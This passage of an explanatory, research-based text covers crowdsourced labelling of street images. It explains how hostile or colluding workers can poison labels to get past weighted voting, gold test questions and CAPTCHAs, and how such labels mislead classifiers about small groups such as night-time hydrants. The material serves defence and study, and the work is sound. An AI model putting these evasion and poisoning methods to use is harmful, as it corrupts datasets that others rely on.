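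Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time. A majority vote, with ties broken at random, cut the error rate to 9.03%. At least one of the three workers was wrong on 40.21% of the images, so all three were right on 59.79%. All three agreed on 60.27%, which means they chose the same wrong class on 0.48%, or about 240 images. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would have happened on only three or four images.

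The difference arises because people tend to confuse the same things. In Wei and colleagues' data, workers confused trucks and automobiles with each other far more often than any other pair. More than 99% of the labels that all three workers agreed on were still correct. But requiring unanimity left nearly 40% of the images without a label, and the remaining errors were concentrated in the classes that people find hard to tell apart.

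When a whole crowd lacks the necessary knowledge, its members can agree on wrong labels for almost an entire class. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 specialists to examine the 13,450 wild animal pictures in the ImageNet-1k validation set. The specialists found that 12.3% were mislabelled. Of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", a rare and endangered species, 48 were mislabelled, and almost all of those showed pet ferrets indoors. Of the pictures labelled "crane", 22% showed herons or egrets. Luccioni and Rolnick think the main cause was most likely the workers' inexperience, together with mistakes in the photographers' captions, which the search engines had relied on.

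ImageNet's builders had checked their labels twice and found hardly any errors. Deng and colleagues reported that an independent group of people judged 99.7% of the sampled labels correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* describes a second check, in which the team found five errors in 1,500 test images, again 99.7% correct. The team had divided the new images randomly between the validation and test sets, so both should contain similar errors. If the 1,500 images were a fair sample, about 400 showed wild animals, and at the specialists' error rate about 50 of those had the wrong label. The team appears to have missed most of these errors, probably because its members knew no more about wild animals than the workers did.

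Even workers who are asked to look for a mistake can replace it with another one. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Mechanical Turk workers reviewed images whose labels an algorithm had flagged as doubtful. One ImageNet picture had the label "tick", and the algorithm proposed "scorpion". The workers could choose either label, "both" or "neither". They did not choose "neither", although the animal was a camel spider, which is not a tick or a true scorpion.

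Software can also make workers' answers depend on each other. In the project of Sharma and colleagues, students corrected boxes and class names that a detection model had proposed, and everyone who saw a picture saw the same proposals. If the model called a van a minibus and five students accepted this without looking closely, their unanimous vote would reflect only the model's guess. To catch students who accepted everything, the organisers mixed in pictures with known answers and deliberately wrong proposals.

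A similar problem arises if workers secretly ask an AI model for the answers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found that a language model gave very consistent labels when asked repeatedly about the same texts, and warned that high agreement does not necessarily mean high quality. If five workers consult the same model about a hydrant, their matching labels may reflect only the model's answer, not five independent judgments.

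*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) accepts an entry from an old medical directory when two AI models read it identically, and explicitly requires the models' errors to be independent. One pair of models had error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most 0.4% of entries. Yi recommends pairing models from different developers to keep their errors independent, and having a person check a random sample of the agreed answers, because agreement alone cannot reveal a shared mistake.

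The company could do the same with its unanimous labels, as long as the checker knows more than the crowd. Some street hydrants look like short posts, and workers from places without such hydrants may all label them "bollard". A sixth worker from the same crowd would probably make the same mistake, but a firefighter would recognize the hydrant.

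## Weighting workers by reliability, and workers who disguise themselves

A majority vote counts every worker's answer equally. A requester can instead give more weight to workers who are usually right. The requester seldom knows who they are, so software estimates each worker's reliability from the answers themselves. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It works well against workers who lie all the time, but someone who lies rarely can gain enough influence to outvote honest workers.

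### How the Dawid–Skene model weighs answers

The model represents each worker with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true class. In the hydrant row, a good worker might have 0.95 under "hydrant" and 0.03 under "bollard". Under the model's assumptions, these rates stay constant and workers make mistakes independently.

If the company knew the matrices, it could work out the most probable class of every image. Let *π*(*c*) be the share of images in class *c*, and *h*₁(*a*₁ | *c*) the probability that worker 1 gives the answer *a*₁ when the true class is *c*. The probability that an image belongs to class *c* is then proportional to

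*π*(*c*) × *h*₁(*a*₁ | *c*) × *h*₂(*a*₂ | *c*) × … × *h*₅(*a*₅ | *c*).

If the company knew the classes instead, it could fill in each matrix by counting answers. It knows neither, so the software starts with a guess about each image's class, which can be the share of votes for each class. It estimates the matrices from that guess, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) sets out these steps for two classes.

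Suppose five workers label images of ten hydrants and ten bollards. Three are honest, but each mistakes a different hydrant for a bollard. The other two are hostile and click "bollard" for every image. Those three hydrants each get three votes for "bollard" and two for "hydrant", so a majority vote mislabels them.

The software first estimates from the vote shares that an honest worker recognises 93% of hydrants and 73% of bollards, and that the hostile workers label every hydrant and every bollard "bollard". Because the hostile workers give this answer whatever the picture shows, their votes multiply the probability of both classes by 1, and they lose all their weight in the first round.

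The software takes longer to correct the labels of the three disputed hydrants. The estimated probability that they are hydrants starts at 40% and falls to 30%, because the first estimate of how common hydrants are is too low. It then rises to 55%, 87% and 99% as the estimates of the honest workers' reliability improve, and all 20 images end up with the correct label. A worker who always gave the wrong answer would help the attacker even less, because the software would start counting each of that worker's "bollard" labels as evidence for a hydrant.

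The matrix can also expose a worker who lies about only one class. A method that gave each worker one overall score would give a lot of weight to a worker who calls every hydrant "background" and is right about everything else. In the Dawid–Skene model, this worker is equally likely to answer "background" for a hydrant and for real background, so that answer doesn't affect the choice between the two.

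The company would have little data for such estimates, though, because each of its 1,000 accounts labels only about five hydrants. From five answers, it could identify someone who lies about all of them, but not someone who lies about only one.

The Dawid–Skene model also needs honest workers to win most of the votes at the start. Tahmasebian and colleagues added workers who always lied to two collections of crowd answers, one comparing products and one judging tweets. The accuracy of a majority vote fell almost in proportion to the number of liars. Dawid–Skene held up better at first, but its accuracy dropped to zero once liars made up more than 40% to 50% of the workers, because beyond that point it mistakes each group for the other.

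### Lying about one hydrant in ten

Suppose hostile workers lie only about hydrants photographed at night, which are a tenth of all hydrants. For simplicity, suppose also that hydrants and bollards are the only classes and are equally common. Honest workers are right 80% of the time, which is close to the average in both of Tahmasebian and colleagues' collections.

An honest worker says "hydrant" for 80% of hydrants and 20% of bollards, so that answer counts 4 to 1 in favour of a hydrant. A hostile worker says "bollard" for every bollard and for 10% of hydrants, so that answer counts 10 to 1 in favour of a bollard. If three honest workers say "hydrant" for a hydrant photographed at night and two hostile workers say "bollard", the honest answers together count 64 to 1 for a hydrant and the hostile answers 100 to 1 for a bollard. The weighted vote therefore labels the hydrant as a bollard,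 although a simple majority vote would have labelled it correctly.

The attack works here because the honest workers are mediocre. If they were right 95% of the time, each honest answer would carry odds of 19 to 1, and three together would carry odds of 6,859 to 1, far outweighing the two hostile answers.

Tahmasebian and colleagues also tested this kind of attack. Their hostile workers lied about a chosen 20% of the product comparisons or 10% of the tweets and answered everything else truthfully. Dawid–Skene had been among the best methods against constant liars, but it was now among the worst at protecting the chosen items. Its overall accuracy stayed high, so the damage would be hard to notice. Overall accuracy generally rose as the team added attackers, because the attackers gave so many correct answers about the other items.

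A neural network that infers the labels without explicitly scoring each worker protected the chosen items better. So did a form of majority vote that penalises workers who, on disputed items, give answers that few others share. The attackers needed to know only the right answers, not what other workers had said, so anyone who can label the images correctly could attempt the same attack.

### Lying where the vote is close

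An attacker who can see the honest answers can choose more precisely. Miao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows that the requester uses Dawid–Skene and who has every honest worker's answers, perhaps by intercepting them on their way to the server. The attacker looks for the set of hostile answers that maximises

(number of labels changed) + *λ* × (total estimated reliability of the hostile workers),

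where *λ* sets how much the disguise matters. The team set it to 1.

There are too many combinations of answers to try them all, so the attacker's software treats each hostile answer as a probability between 0 and 1. It runs Dawid–Skene on the combined data and shifts each probability in the direction that raises the total. It repeats this until the probabilities settle, then rounds each to a yes or a no. The resulting workers agree with the crowd on images where they can't overturn its label, which raises their estimated reliability, and lie where honest workers are divided.

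The team tried this on three collections of real answers, adding hostile workers who each labelled as many randomly chosen items as an average honest worker. Only one collection consisted of pictures: 2,134 photographs of smiling faces. For these, 64 people had judged whether the smiles showed real enjoyment, with about eight people judging each face. With 27% hostile workers, nearly half of the labels changed. Because the task had only two classes, the new labels matched the old ones hardly more often than random guesses would have. Workers who always contradicted the crowd, or who answered at random, changed very few labels.

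When two hostile workers each gave 250 answers, slightly fewer than the average honest worker, they changed more than 10% of the smile labels, affecting over 200 faces.

By contrast, on 1,000 tweets with 20 honest answers each, the attack changed at most about 2% of the labels when 27% of the workers were hostile. The extra answers must have helped, but they don't fully explain the difference from the smile labels. The attack also changed a smaller share of labels in a set of product comparisons, which had only three answers per item. People probably disagree more about whether a smile is genuine than about whether two descriptions refer to the same product. Labels for most hydrants in daylight should therefore be much safer than the smile labels, but labels for hydrants half buried in snow may not be.

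Tahmasebian and colleagues object that Miao and colleagues counted every label that changed, including any that the attack accidentally corrected, so fewer than half of the smile labels may have become wrong even though half changed. Tahmasebian and colleagues measured accuracy against the true answers instead, and found that a version of the same attack brought it to zero with far fewer hostile workers than constant lying did. Their tests included what appears to be the same set of 1,000 tweets, with 20 answers per tweet, so that many answers delay the collapse in accuracy but do not prevent it.

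Weighted averages of numbers have a similar weakness. Fang and colleagues exploited it in crowdsourced numerical ratings, then reduced it by taking medians across groups of workers or removing the most influential workers.

### When the attacker also chooses the items

Miao and colleagues assumed that attackers had to label whatever the platform gave them and knew how it would combine the answers. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, drops both assumptions. Its attacker chooses the items as well as the answers, and plans the attack against a substitute aggregation method, such as Dawid–Skene, hoping it will also work against the requester's unknown method.

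A false label that wins under one method of combining answers will often win under another, because many methods have the same form. Each answer adds some weight to each class, and the class with the highest total wins. In a majority vote every answer has the same weight, while in Dawid–Skene the weights are the logarithms of the entries in the worker's confusion matrix.

The team added five hostile workers to each of four collections of answers about text and let them label half of the items. The table shows how often the attack turned a correct label into a wrong one. Each figure is an average over eight target methods and two stand-ins, Dawid–Skene and a simpler related method that gives each worker a single score. The figures for the share of answers from hostile workers assume that each of the five labelled half of the collection.

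| Task | Honest answers per item | Hostile share of workers | Hostile share of answers | Correct labels made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging tweets | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Ordering events | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Checking whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Comparing products | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

On the product comparisons, fewer than 3% of the workers mislabelled more than half of the items, but this share makes the attack look more efficient than it was, because those workers also supplied nearly half of the answers. Five accomplices who all choose the same item outnumber its three honest workers, so they could outvote them without disguising themselves. A limit on the number of answers per account would have prevented much of this.

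The attack also depends on seeing honest workers' answers. In another test, Chen and colleagues let the hostile workers see those answers for only 30% of the items, and label only those items. They used one hostile worker in the product comparisons and five in each of the other three collections. The attack made 1.84% of the correct labels wrong in ordering events, 1.39% in checking sentences, 0.30% in comparing products and 0.16% in judging tweets. A crowd worker would usually see none of the other workers' answers.

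Neither team trained a vision model on the corrupted labels, and the smile pictures are the only images in either study. The experiments therefore show how an attacker can change labels, but not what a classifier would learn from them.

### Test questions

A requester can also check workers with test questions, or gold questions, which are ordinary-looking images whose class the requester already knows. The control words in reCAPTCHA had the same purpose. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, describe the default settings on Figure Eight, a labelling platform formerly called CrowdFlower. New workers first took a quiz of ten test questions. After that, each page of ten questions contained one test question, and workers had to keep their test accuracy at 70% or above.

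Hostile workers can often pass a screening test. Chen and colleagues gave their hostile workers ten randomly chosen test questions. Across the four collections, these attackers averaged 0.75 on ordering events (against 0.84 for normal workers), 0.74 on checking sentences (0.84), 0.87 on judging tweets (0.80) and 0.91 on comparing products (0.79). The team says its attackers outscored normal workers, but they did so on only two of the four collections. Attackers can still pass with lower scores than normal workers. Someone who is right 75% of the time has a 78% chance of getting at least seven out of ten, compared with 94% for someone who is right 84% of the time. A pass mark high enough to exclude most of the attackers would exclude many honest workers too.

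An attacker who lies only about hydrants would find the test even easier. If the company drew its test images at random, only 2% would show hydrants, and fewer than a fifth of ten-question quizzes would include one. If it used one image from each class, the attacker would still get nine out of ten. To catch this attacker, the company would have to score each class separately and show each worker several hydrants, including some photographed at night.

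Attackers who work together may also learn which questions are tests. Good test questions are expensive to prepare, so requesters reuse a small set, and far more workers see each one than see an ordinary question. Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that exploits this by turning each question into a short fingerprint and sending it to a shared server, which counts how often members of the group have seen that question. Questions with unusually high counts are probably tests. The members can answer those carefully and the rest however they like.

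For a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 tests, they calculated that the plug-in would recognise a test question with more than 99.9% probability once 50 workers had used it. They then simulated the plug-in on records from two real jobs in which workers had classified political sentences. In the larger job, workers who answered only the flagged questions properly would have saved about half their time. Their test accuracy would have fallen by about 4% but stayed above the 70% limit.

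These simulations assumed that every worker was in the group. If only 10% were, Checco and colleagues estimate that the time saved would be negligible, because the counts would grow too slowly. But a poisoner wants to corrupt labels, not to save time, and can gain from recognising tests even late in a job. Suppose the company hides 500 test images in its collection and shows 25 of them to each account. By the end of the job, an attacker with 100 of the 1,000 accounts will have seen each test image an average of five times, and each ordinary image an average of 0.5 times.

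Real workers didn't behave like the simulated ones. When Checco and colleagues gave paid workers a working version of the signals, the workers spent longer on the questions flagged as tests but did not neglect the others. Their average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. These were ordinary workers, so the result is only weak evidence of how someone who intends to do harm would behave.

The obvious remedy is a larger set of test questions, but raising the share of tests from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added an estimated 54% to the cost of labelling. Showing the least-used test first made no significant difference in the simulation. Checco and colleagues think that generating new tests automatically would work better, as long as the tests' fingerprints differ enough. Software may also be able to answer some checks without first identifying them. In a talk, Pei and Yue (2022) described a program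 that automatically picks the answers to multiple-choice attention checks, the simple questions that catch inattentive workers.

### Finding accounts that work together

A disguised worker may look reliable until their answers are compared with an accomplice's. Honest workers sometimes give the same wrong answer, but accounts following the same instructions do so much more often. Traganitis and Giannakis, in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for this pattern in a table of how often each pair of workers agrees.

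If honest workers follow the Dawid–Skene model, their confusion matrices determine how often they agree with one another and with everyone else. With *K* classes, every honest worker's column in the table is then a mixture of at most *K*² basic patterns. The columns of colluding workers need not fit those patterns. The method removes irregularities from the table and divides the workers into two groups by the shape of their columns. To decide which group is honest, it either assumes the larger one is or asks the requester to name one trusted worker.

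The second option can work even when most workers are hostile. In a simulation with 60 workers and three classes, the hostile workers all gave the same wrong answer for half of the items and answered the rest correctly. With one trusted worker, the method beat the alternatives for most proportions of hostile workers. Traganitis and Giannakis also added simulated attackers to real answers about 108 bird pictures and 807 dog pictures. Majority voting and Dawid–Skene began to lose accuracy with very few attackers, while the new method remained accurate with far more.

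The attackers on the real pictures lied about 90% of the items, which made them easy to notice. The lowest share in the simulations was 10%, but a worker who lies about every hydrant lies about only 2% of the company's images. The method also assumes that attackers cannot see honest answers, so it does not cover the attackers in Miao and colleagues' study. Finally, it requires more than *K*² honest workers, where *K* is the number of classes. For ten classes that means more than 100, which the company has.

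The greater difficulty for the company is that its workers label few of the same images. If each account labels 250 of the 50,000 images at random, two accounts have only 1.25 images in common on average, compared with about 200 items in the simulation. Random assignment keeps accomplices from voting together, but it also leaves the company little evidence that they are accomplices. The company could get around this by giving all workers the same small set of images, including many hydrants, in addition to their own. It would not need to know the correct labels for that set.

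### What a fake worker costs

A limit on answers per account is useful only if accounts are hard to obtain. Tahmasebian and colleagues note that social networks usually use information such as internet addresses and the links between users to look for fake accounts, while some crowdsourcing methods compare the answers that accounts give to test questions. A paid platform can also check identity documents and bank details. Websites with unpaid visitors have relied mainly on image puzzles.

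CAPTCHAs stopped keeping software out some time ago. In *Observing CAPTCHAS “in the Wild”*, Searles and Tsudik report on 1,400 people who solved 14,000 puzzles of various kinds, and compare their results with those of automated attacks published by other researchers.

| Puzzle | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, choosing images | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
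| hCaptcha, choosing images | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |

Searles and Tsudik conclude that such puzzles can no longer distinguish people from programs. The programs in the table are older than today's vision models, which presumably do at least as well. Training material is also easy to find. Hugging Face's *ReCAPTCHAv2-29k*, a free collection for research and teaching, contains more than 5,000 hydrant pictures taken from Google's puzzle and labelled by hand.

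The same kind of software can do most of a fake worker's job. Any model that recognises bollards and litter bins can supply the correct answers that build up a reputation, so the attacker no longer has to pay people for them. On a platform that pays three cents an answer, 100 accounts that each label 250 images earn $750 if the company approves their work. The main remaining expense is getting each account through the platform's identity checks.

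### When most of the workers are hostile

If accounts are cheap enough, attackers may outnumber honest workers. No method can then identify the honest ones from the answers alone. For example, if workers rate how well each picture shows a hydrant, the attackers could choose a different set of pictures and rate them exactly as honest workers would if those pictures showed hydrants. Both groups' answers would be equally consistent, so the requester would have no reason to prefer either.

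Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that the requester can still succeed by rating a small number of items itself. The honest workers, a share *α* of the total, roughly agree with one another, so they form one large group. At most 1/*α* separate groups of that size can exist, which means at most two if 40% of the workers are honest. The requester compares each group with its own ratings and keeps the one that fits best. Most pairs of workers have rated nothing in common, so the algorithm finds the groups from patterns in the whole table of ratings.

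The proof holds even if hostile workers collude and know exactly how honest ones behave. But it requires random assignment, honest workers who make independent errors and rank items roughly as the requester would, and a requester who rates its own items after the workers have finished. The method selects good items rather than assigning a class to every image, so it would suit a requester picking real hydrants out of search results better than one sorting 50,000 crops into ten classes.

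The number of items the requester must rate does not grow with the size of the collection, and neither does the number each worker must rate when there are as many workers as items. Suppose a share *β* of the items is good, and the average quality of the selected items may fall short of the best possible by *ε*. Each worker must then rate a number of items proportional to 1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴), and the requester must rate a number proportional to ln(1/*αβε*)/(*βε*²).

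If 40% of workers are honest, half of the items are good and the tolerance is 0.1, these formulas give 312,500 ratings per worker and about 780 for the requester, both still to be multiplied by constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The per-worker figure is more than six times the company's entire collection. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this figure is probably higher than necessary, but that the requester's is close to the minimum. An employee who checks 270 images an hour could rate 780 in about three hours.

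## What mislabelled fire hydrants do to a classifier

Once a false label wins the annotators' vote, the training code treats it like any other label. Its effect on the classifier depends mostly on the labels of similar images. Sixty false labels that are all on images of hydrants at night may reduce the classifier's accuracy on such images more than thousands scattered across the whole collection would.

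### How many hydrants the attacker must relabel

If all 1,000 hydrants are equally easy to recognise and attackers get 400 of them relabelled as background, the model should give every hydrant the same probability *x* of being a hydrant. As before, each label's pull is proportional to 1 minus the probability of its class. The 600 correct labels therefore pull *x* up with strength 600(1 − *x*), and the 400 false ones pull it down with strength 400*x*. Training settles at *x* = 0.6, where the two are equal. The model still classifies the hydrants correctly, but with less confidence than before.

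Some pictures are ambiguous even without an attack. Let *p* be the probability that an image of a certain appearance shows a hydrant, and *q* the probability that it shows background. If attackers relabel a share *r* of the hydrants as background, a model that fits the labels gives "hydrant" the probability (1 − *r*)*p* and "background" the probability *q* + *rp*. Background wins when

*r* > (*p* − *q*) / 2*p*.

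For a clear hydrant, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the attacker must relabel more than half. For a hydrant half buried in snow, with *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.3, relabelling about 29% is enough. An attacker who relabels 300 hydrants chosen at random would therefore make the model miss the snowy ones but still identify the clear ones.

The attacker needs many more false labels if they don't all name the same wrong class. If the false labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each wrong class receives only *r*/9 of the labels on clear hydrants, and none outnumbers "hydrant" until *r* passes 90%.

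| Type of hydrant | Share to relabel, all as background | Share to relabel, spread over nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 90% |
| Ambiguous (*p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.3) | 29% | 51% |

These figures assume that only hydrants get false labels. If every class has the same evenly spread noise, some background images are also labelled "hydrant", the two effects offset each other, and the threshold for the ambiguous hydrant rises to 90% as well. Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022). With *K* classes, certain networks still approach the best possible classifier as training data grows without limit, provided the share of evenly spread false labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten classes. The proof doesn't guarantee this result for a dataset with only 1,000 hydrants.

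### Sixty false labels in 50,000

An attacker who cares only about some hydrants needs far fewer false labels. Suppose attackers get 60 of the 100 night hydrants relabelled as background. If each label is decided by a majority of five answers, this takes at least 180 false answers, three for each image. The 60 labels make up 0.12% of the collection and 6% of the hydrants.

If the model treats all hydrants alike, *r* is 6% and the false labels don't change how it classifies them. But if it has learned to tell night hydrants from the rest, *r* is 60% for that group, and the model assigns them a probability of 0.6 for background and 0.4 for hydrant. It then misses every night hydrant, but its overall accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.8% (see the earlier table of attacks).

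The result therefore depends on whether the model separates night hydrants from daytime ones, although the labels don't record the time of day. A dark picture differs from a bright one in nearly every pixel, which should make the separation easier. But a hydrant has the same shape at any hour, and the model learns from the 900 daytime images that this shape means "hydrant".

### Networks that memorise the false labels

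The formula describes a model that averages over similar images. Large networks can also learn the label of each training image individually. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that replaced every label in CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, with a random one. One network still learned 100% of the training labels. On new images it was right 9.78% of the time, about as often as guessing. When the team randomised only some of the labels, the networks memorised those too, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

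Memorising takes longer than learning a real pattern. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels and counted the passes through the data needed to fit 95% of the labels. For large collections, their fitted curves level off at about 10 passes for true labels and 35 for random ones. They cite an earlier finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks often learn simple structure before they fit noise. A network trained on a mixture of true and false labels should therefore behave roughly as the formula predicts at first and memorise the exceptions later.

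Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled a share of one CIFAR-10 class as another and trained a network until it made no errors on its training labels. They repeated this for shares from zero to 100%. The share of new images from that class that the network misread stayed close to the share they had relabelled. If the formula held, the network would have misread almost none of the class until the relabelled share reached 50%, and then almost all of it.

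Applied to clear hydrants, the two patterns look like this:

| Hydrants relabelled as background | Missed if the model follows the formula | Missed if the model memorises every label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | About 10% |
| 30% | 0% | About 30% |
| 60% | 100% | About 60% |

One way to understand the last column is to imagine a classifier that gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If 30% of the training hydrants have a false label, about 30% of new hydrants will most resemble one of those and get its label. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that such a classifier behaves this way under mild assumptions, and suspect that something similar happens inside neural networks.

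When fewer than 50% of hydrants are mislabelled, stopping training early protects hydrants from misclassification, because the network has not yet memorised the false labels. Above 50%, stopping early makes things worse, because most hydrants carry the false label and the network learns that pattern first. Nakkiran and Bansal confirmed that when they stopped training a network early, its errors no longer matched the false labels.

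Another of their experiments is relevant to the night hydrants. They labelled every CIFAR-10 picture either "animal" or "object", then relabelled 30% of the cats, or 3% of the collection, as objects. The trained network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects and got the other animals mostly right, although no label identified which animals were cats. A network can therefore limit an error to a group that the labels do not name. But cats were a tenth of that collection, while night hydrants are 0.2% of the company's. The effect also did not appear in a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs even when trained with correct labels.

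Memorised labels may not spoil everything a network has learned. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) examined networks trained on random labels with data augmentation, the common practice of showing a network altered copies of each picture, such as crops. It reports that only the last layers fitted the random labels, while the earlier layers learned useful visual features. If the same holds for a poisoned hydrant classifier, the company might be able to keep most of the network and retrain only the last layers on corrected labels.

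### Why massive noise can be harmless

Studies of false labels can seem to contradict each other. The title of *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a company need not worry about a few hundred dishonest labellers. The researchers kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network was still right more than 90% of the time with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten.

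With 100 random labels for every correct one, the true label was the most common. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 10.9% of the labels on pictures of a seven were "7", and each wrong digit had about 9.9%. With enough examples, the classifier could learn from that lead of one percentage point. Rolnick and colleagues explain that the random labels pull in different directions and roughly cancel out within each batch of images, while the correct ones add up.

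A further test on MNIST used 20 false labels for every correct one and made one wrong digit more and more common among the false labels. Accuracy held up until that digit was nearly as common as the true one, which agrees with the formula. The night hydrants have a much higher share of correct labels than the sevens did, at 40%, but the model learns "background" because the other 60% of labels are all "background".

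The experiments also kept every correct label, whereas an attacker in a crowd replaces correct labels with false ones, leaving the model fewer correct labels to learn from. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining false ones. On MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. In most of their tests, each picture appeared many times with conflicting labels, so a network could not have memorised them all. They got nearly identical results when each false label had a different picture, but they tried this only on MNIST. They assumed throughout that nobody had chosen the false labels to do harm.

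At the other extreme, *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that changing 5% of labels can reduce a model's accuracy or make its training unstable. The attacker picks the changes that push the model's weights furthest from where the unchanged labels would take them. A crowd worker cannot see those weights, so the result is better read as an estimate of how much harm labels alone can do than as what the company should expect from its workers.

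The damage also depends on the kind of model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the effect of changing 20% of the labels on MNIST. Logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per pixel for each class, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, lost less than 1 point.

Massive label noise can leave overall accuracy unharmed if the false labels disagree with one another and plenty of correct ones remain, but a few false labels can be enough to mislead a classifier about a small group of images if they agree and outnumber the correct labels in that group. A company that finds 0.12% of its labels to be false therefore knows almost nothing about its night hydrants until it finds out which images have those labels.

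### Attacks on part of a class

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested how much damage false labels do to one small group of images. They used a trained network to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into 100 groups that the network treated as similar. For each group, they added as many mislabelled pictures as there were real ones and trained a large network on the result. The five worst-hit groups lost 61.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, while accuracy on everything else fell by about 1.3 points. Each attack added about 180 pictures to a training set of 25,000.

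These are the five worst results out of 100, so a typical group would have lost less. The attackers also added pictures, which a crowd worker cannot do, and they knew the design of the victim's network. When they used a different network to find the groups, the worst five lost only about 16 points on average.

An attacker who wants to hide hydrants photographed at night has picked a group that makes sense to people, but the network may not represent those photographs as a group. In a test on photographs of faces, Jagielski and colleagues compared groups defined by age and race with groups found by a network. With two false pictures for each real one, the five worst-hit groups defined by age and race lost an average of 19.2 points of accuracy, while the five worst-hit groups found by the network lost 33.5.

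In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested an attack closer to what crowdworkers could do, because they changed the labels of existing images. They used celebrity photographs labelled as men or women, and changed half, two thirds or four fifths of the labels in each group they attacked. The groups were defined by traits such as age and hair colour. They trained networks of three sizes to tell the men from the women.

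The smallest groups were hard to poison, losing only about 9 points on average even at the higher rates. A group that made up 3% of the training images lost up to about 25 points in the largest network. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks did not separate these groups cleanly because they had to infer traits such as hair colour from the pixels. Night hydrants make up 0.2% of the company's images, so on this evidence the classifier might still recognise most of them after the attack. But darkness is easier to detect than a person's age, and neither team tested a trait like it, so the attack could at worst make the classifier miss every night hydrant.

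Larger networks tolerate randomly scattered false labels better than small ones, but they are more vulnerable to attacks concentrated on one group of images. Rolnick and colleagues found that the accuracy of a 101-layer network fell more slowly than that of small ones as they added random labels. But when Gupta and colleagues changed two thirds of a group's labels, the damage was 22% greater in their largest network than in their smallest. Both results may occur because a larger network can distinguish finer groups, which helps it find the true pattern among random labels but also lets it learn a separate, false label for hydrants at night.

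### Starting from a pretrained model

Most companies would now take a model that has already learned general visual features from a much larger collection and adapt it to their ten classes, rather than train a classifier from scratch on 50,000 images. Meta's DINOv2 learned its features from images without human labels, so dishonest workers had no labels to falsify at that stage, but they can still corrupt the labels used to adapt it.

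Li and Wang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Small-Loss* on 25,331 photographs of skin conditions in eight classes. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its features. They measured balanced accuracy, the average recall across the eight classes, so rare conditions count as much as common ones.

| Share of labels changed | Balanced accuracy, changed at random | Balanced accuracy, changed to a similar condition |
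|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| 10% | 58.3% | 63.8% |
| 20% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| 40% | 45.4% | 53.6% |

The false labels did damage even with good features. Random changes did more damage than changes to a similar condition, which seems to be the opposite of what the formula predicts. This is probably because some classes were very rare. The largest had 12,875 images and the smallest had 239. If 10% of all labels change at random, the smallest class keeps about 215 correct labels and gains about 358 false ones from the other seven classes.

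The company's hydrants are in a similar position. If 10% of all 50,000 labels changed at random, about 900 hydrants would keep their label, and about 540 other images would be wrongly labelled "hydrant". Noise spread across all the labels is much more dangerous to a rare class than to one with many images.

The damage also seems to depend on how much of the pretrained model the company retrains. In Jagielski and colleagues' test on faces, with one false picture for each real one, accuracy on the five worst-hit groups fell by 38.5 points when the team retrained the whole network and by 13.2 points when they retrained only its last layer. Without any attack, however, retraining only the last layer gave 84.6% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for retraining the whole network.

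Newer pretrained models do not necessarily resist false labels better. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, on chest X-rays and corrupted up to 40% of the labels in one set of tests. DINOv3 was generally more accurate on high-resolution images of adults, but they concluded that this advantage did not simply reflect better resistance to false labels.

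The company could also avoid using the crowd's labels. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, can compare a photograph with the words "fire hydrant" without further training. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that false labels in the new task cannot affect a model used this way. But its accuracy was only moderate, and versions adapted with methods that tolerate false labels were more accurate.

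### When the same crowd labels the test

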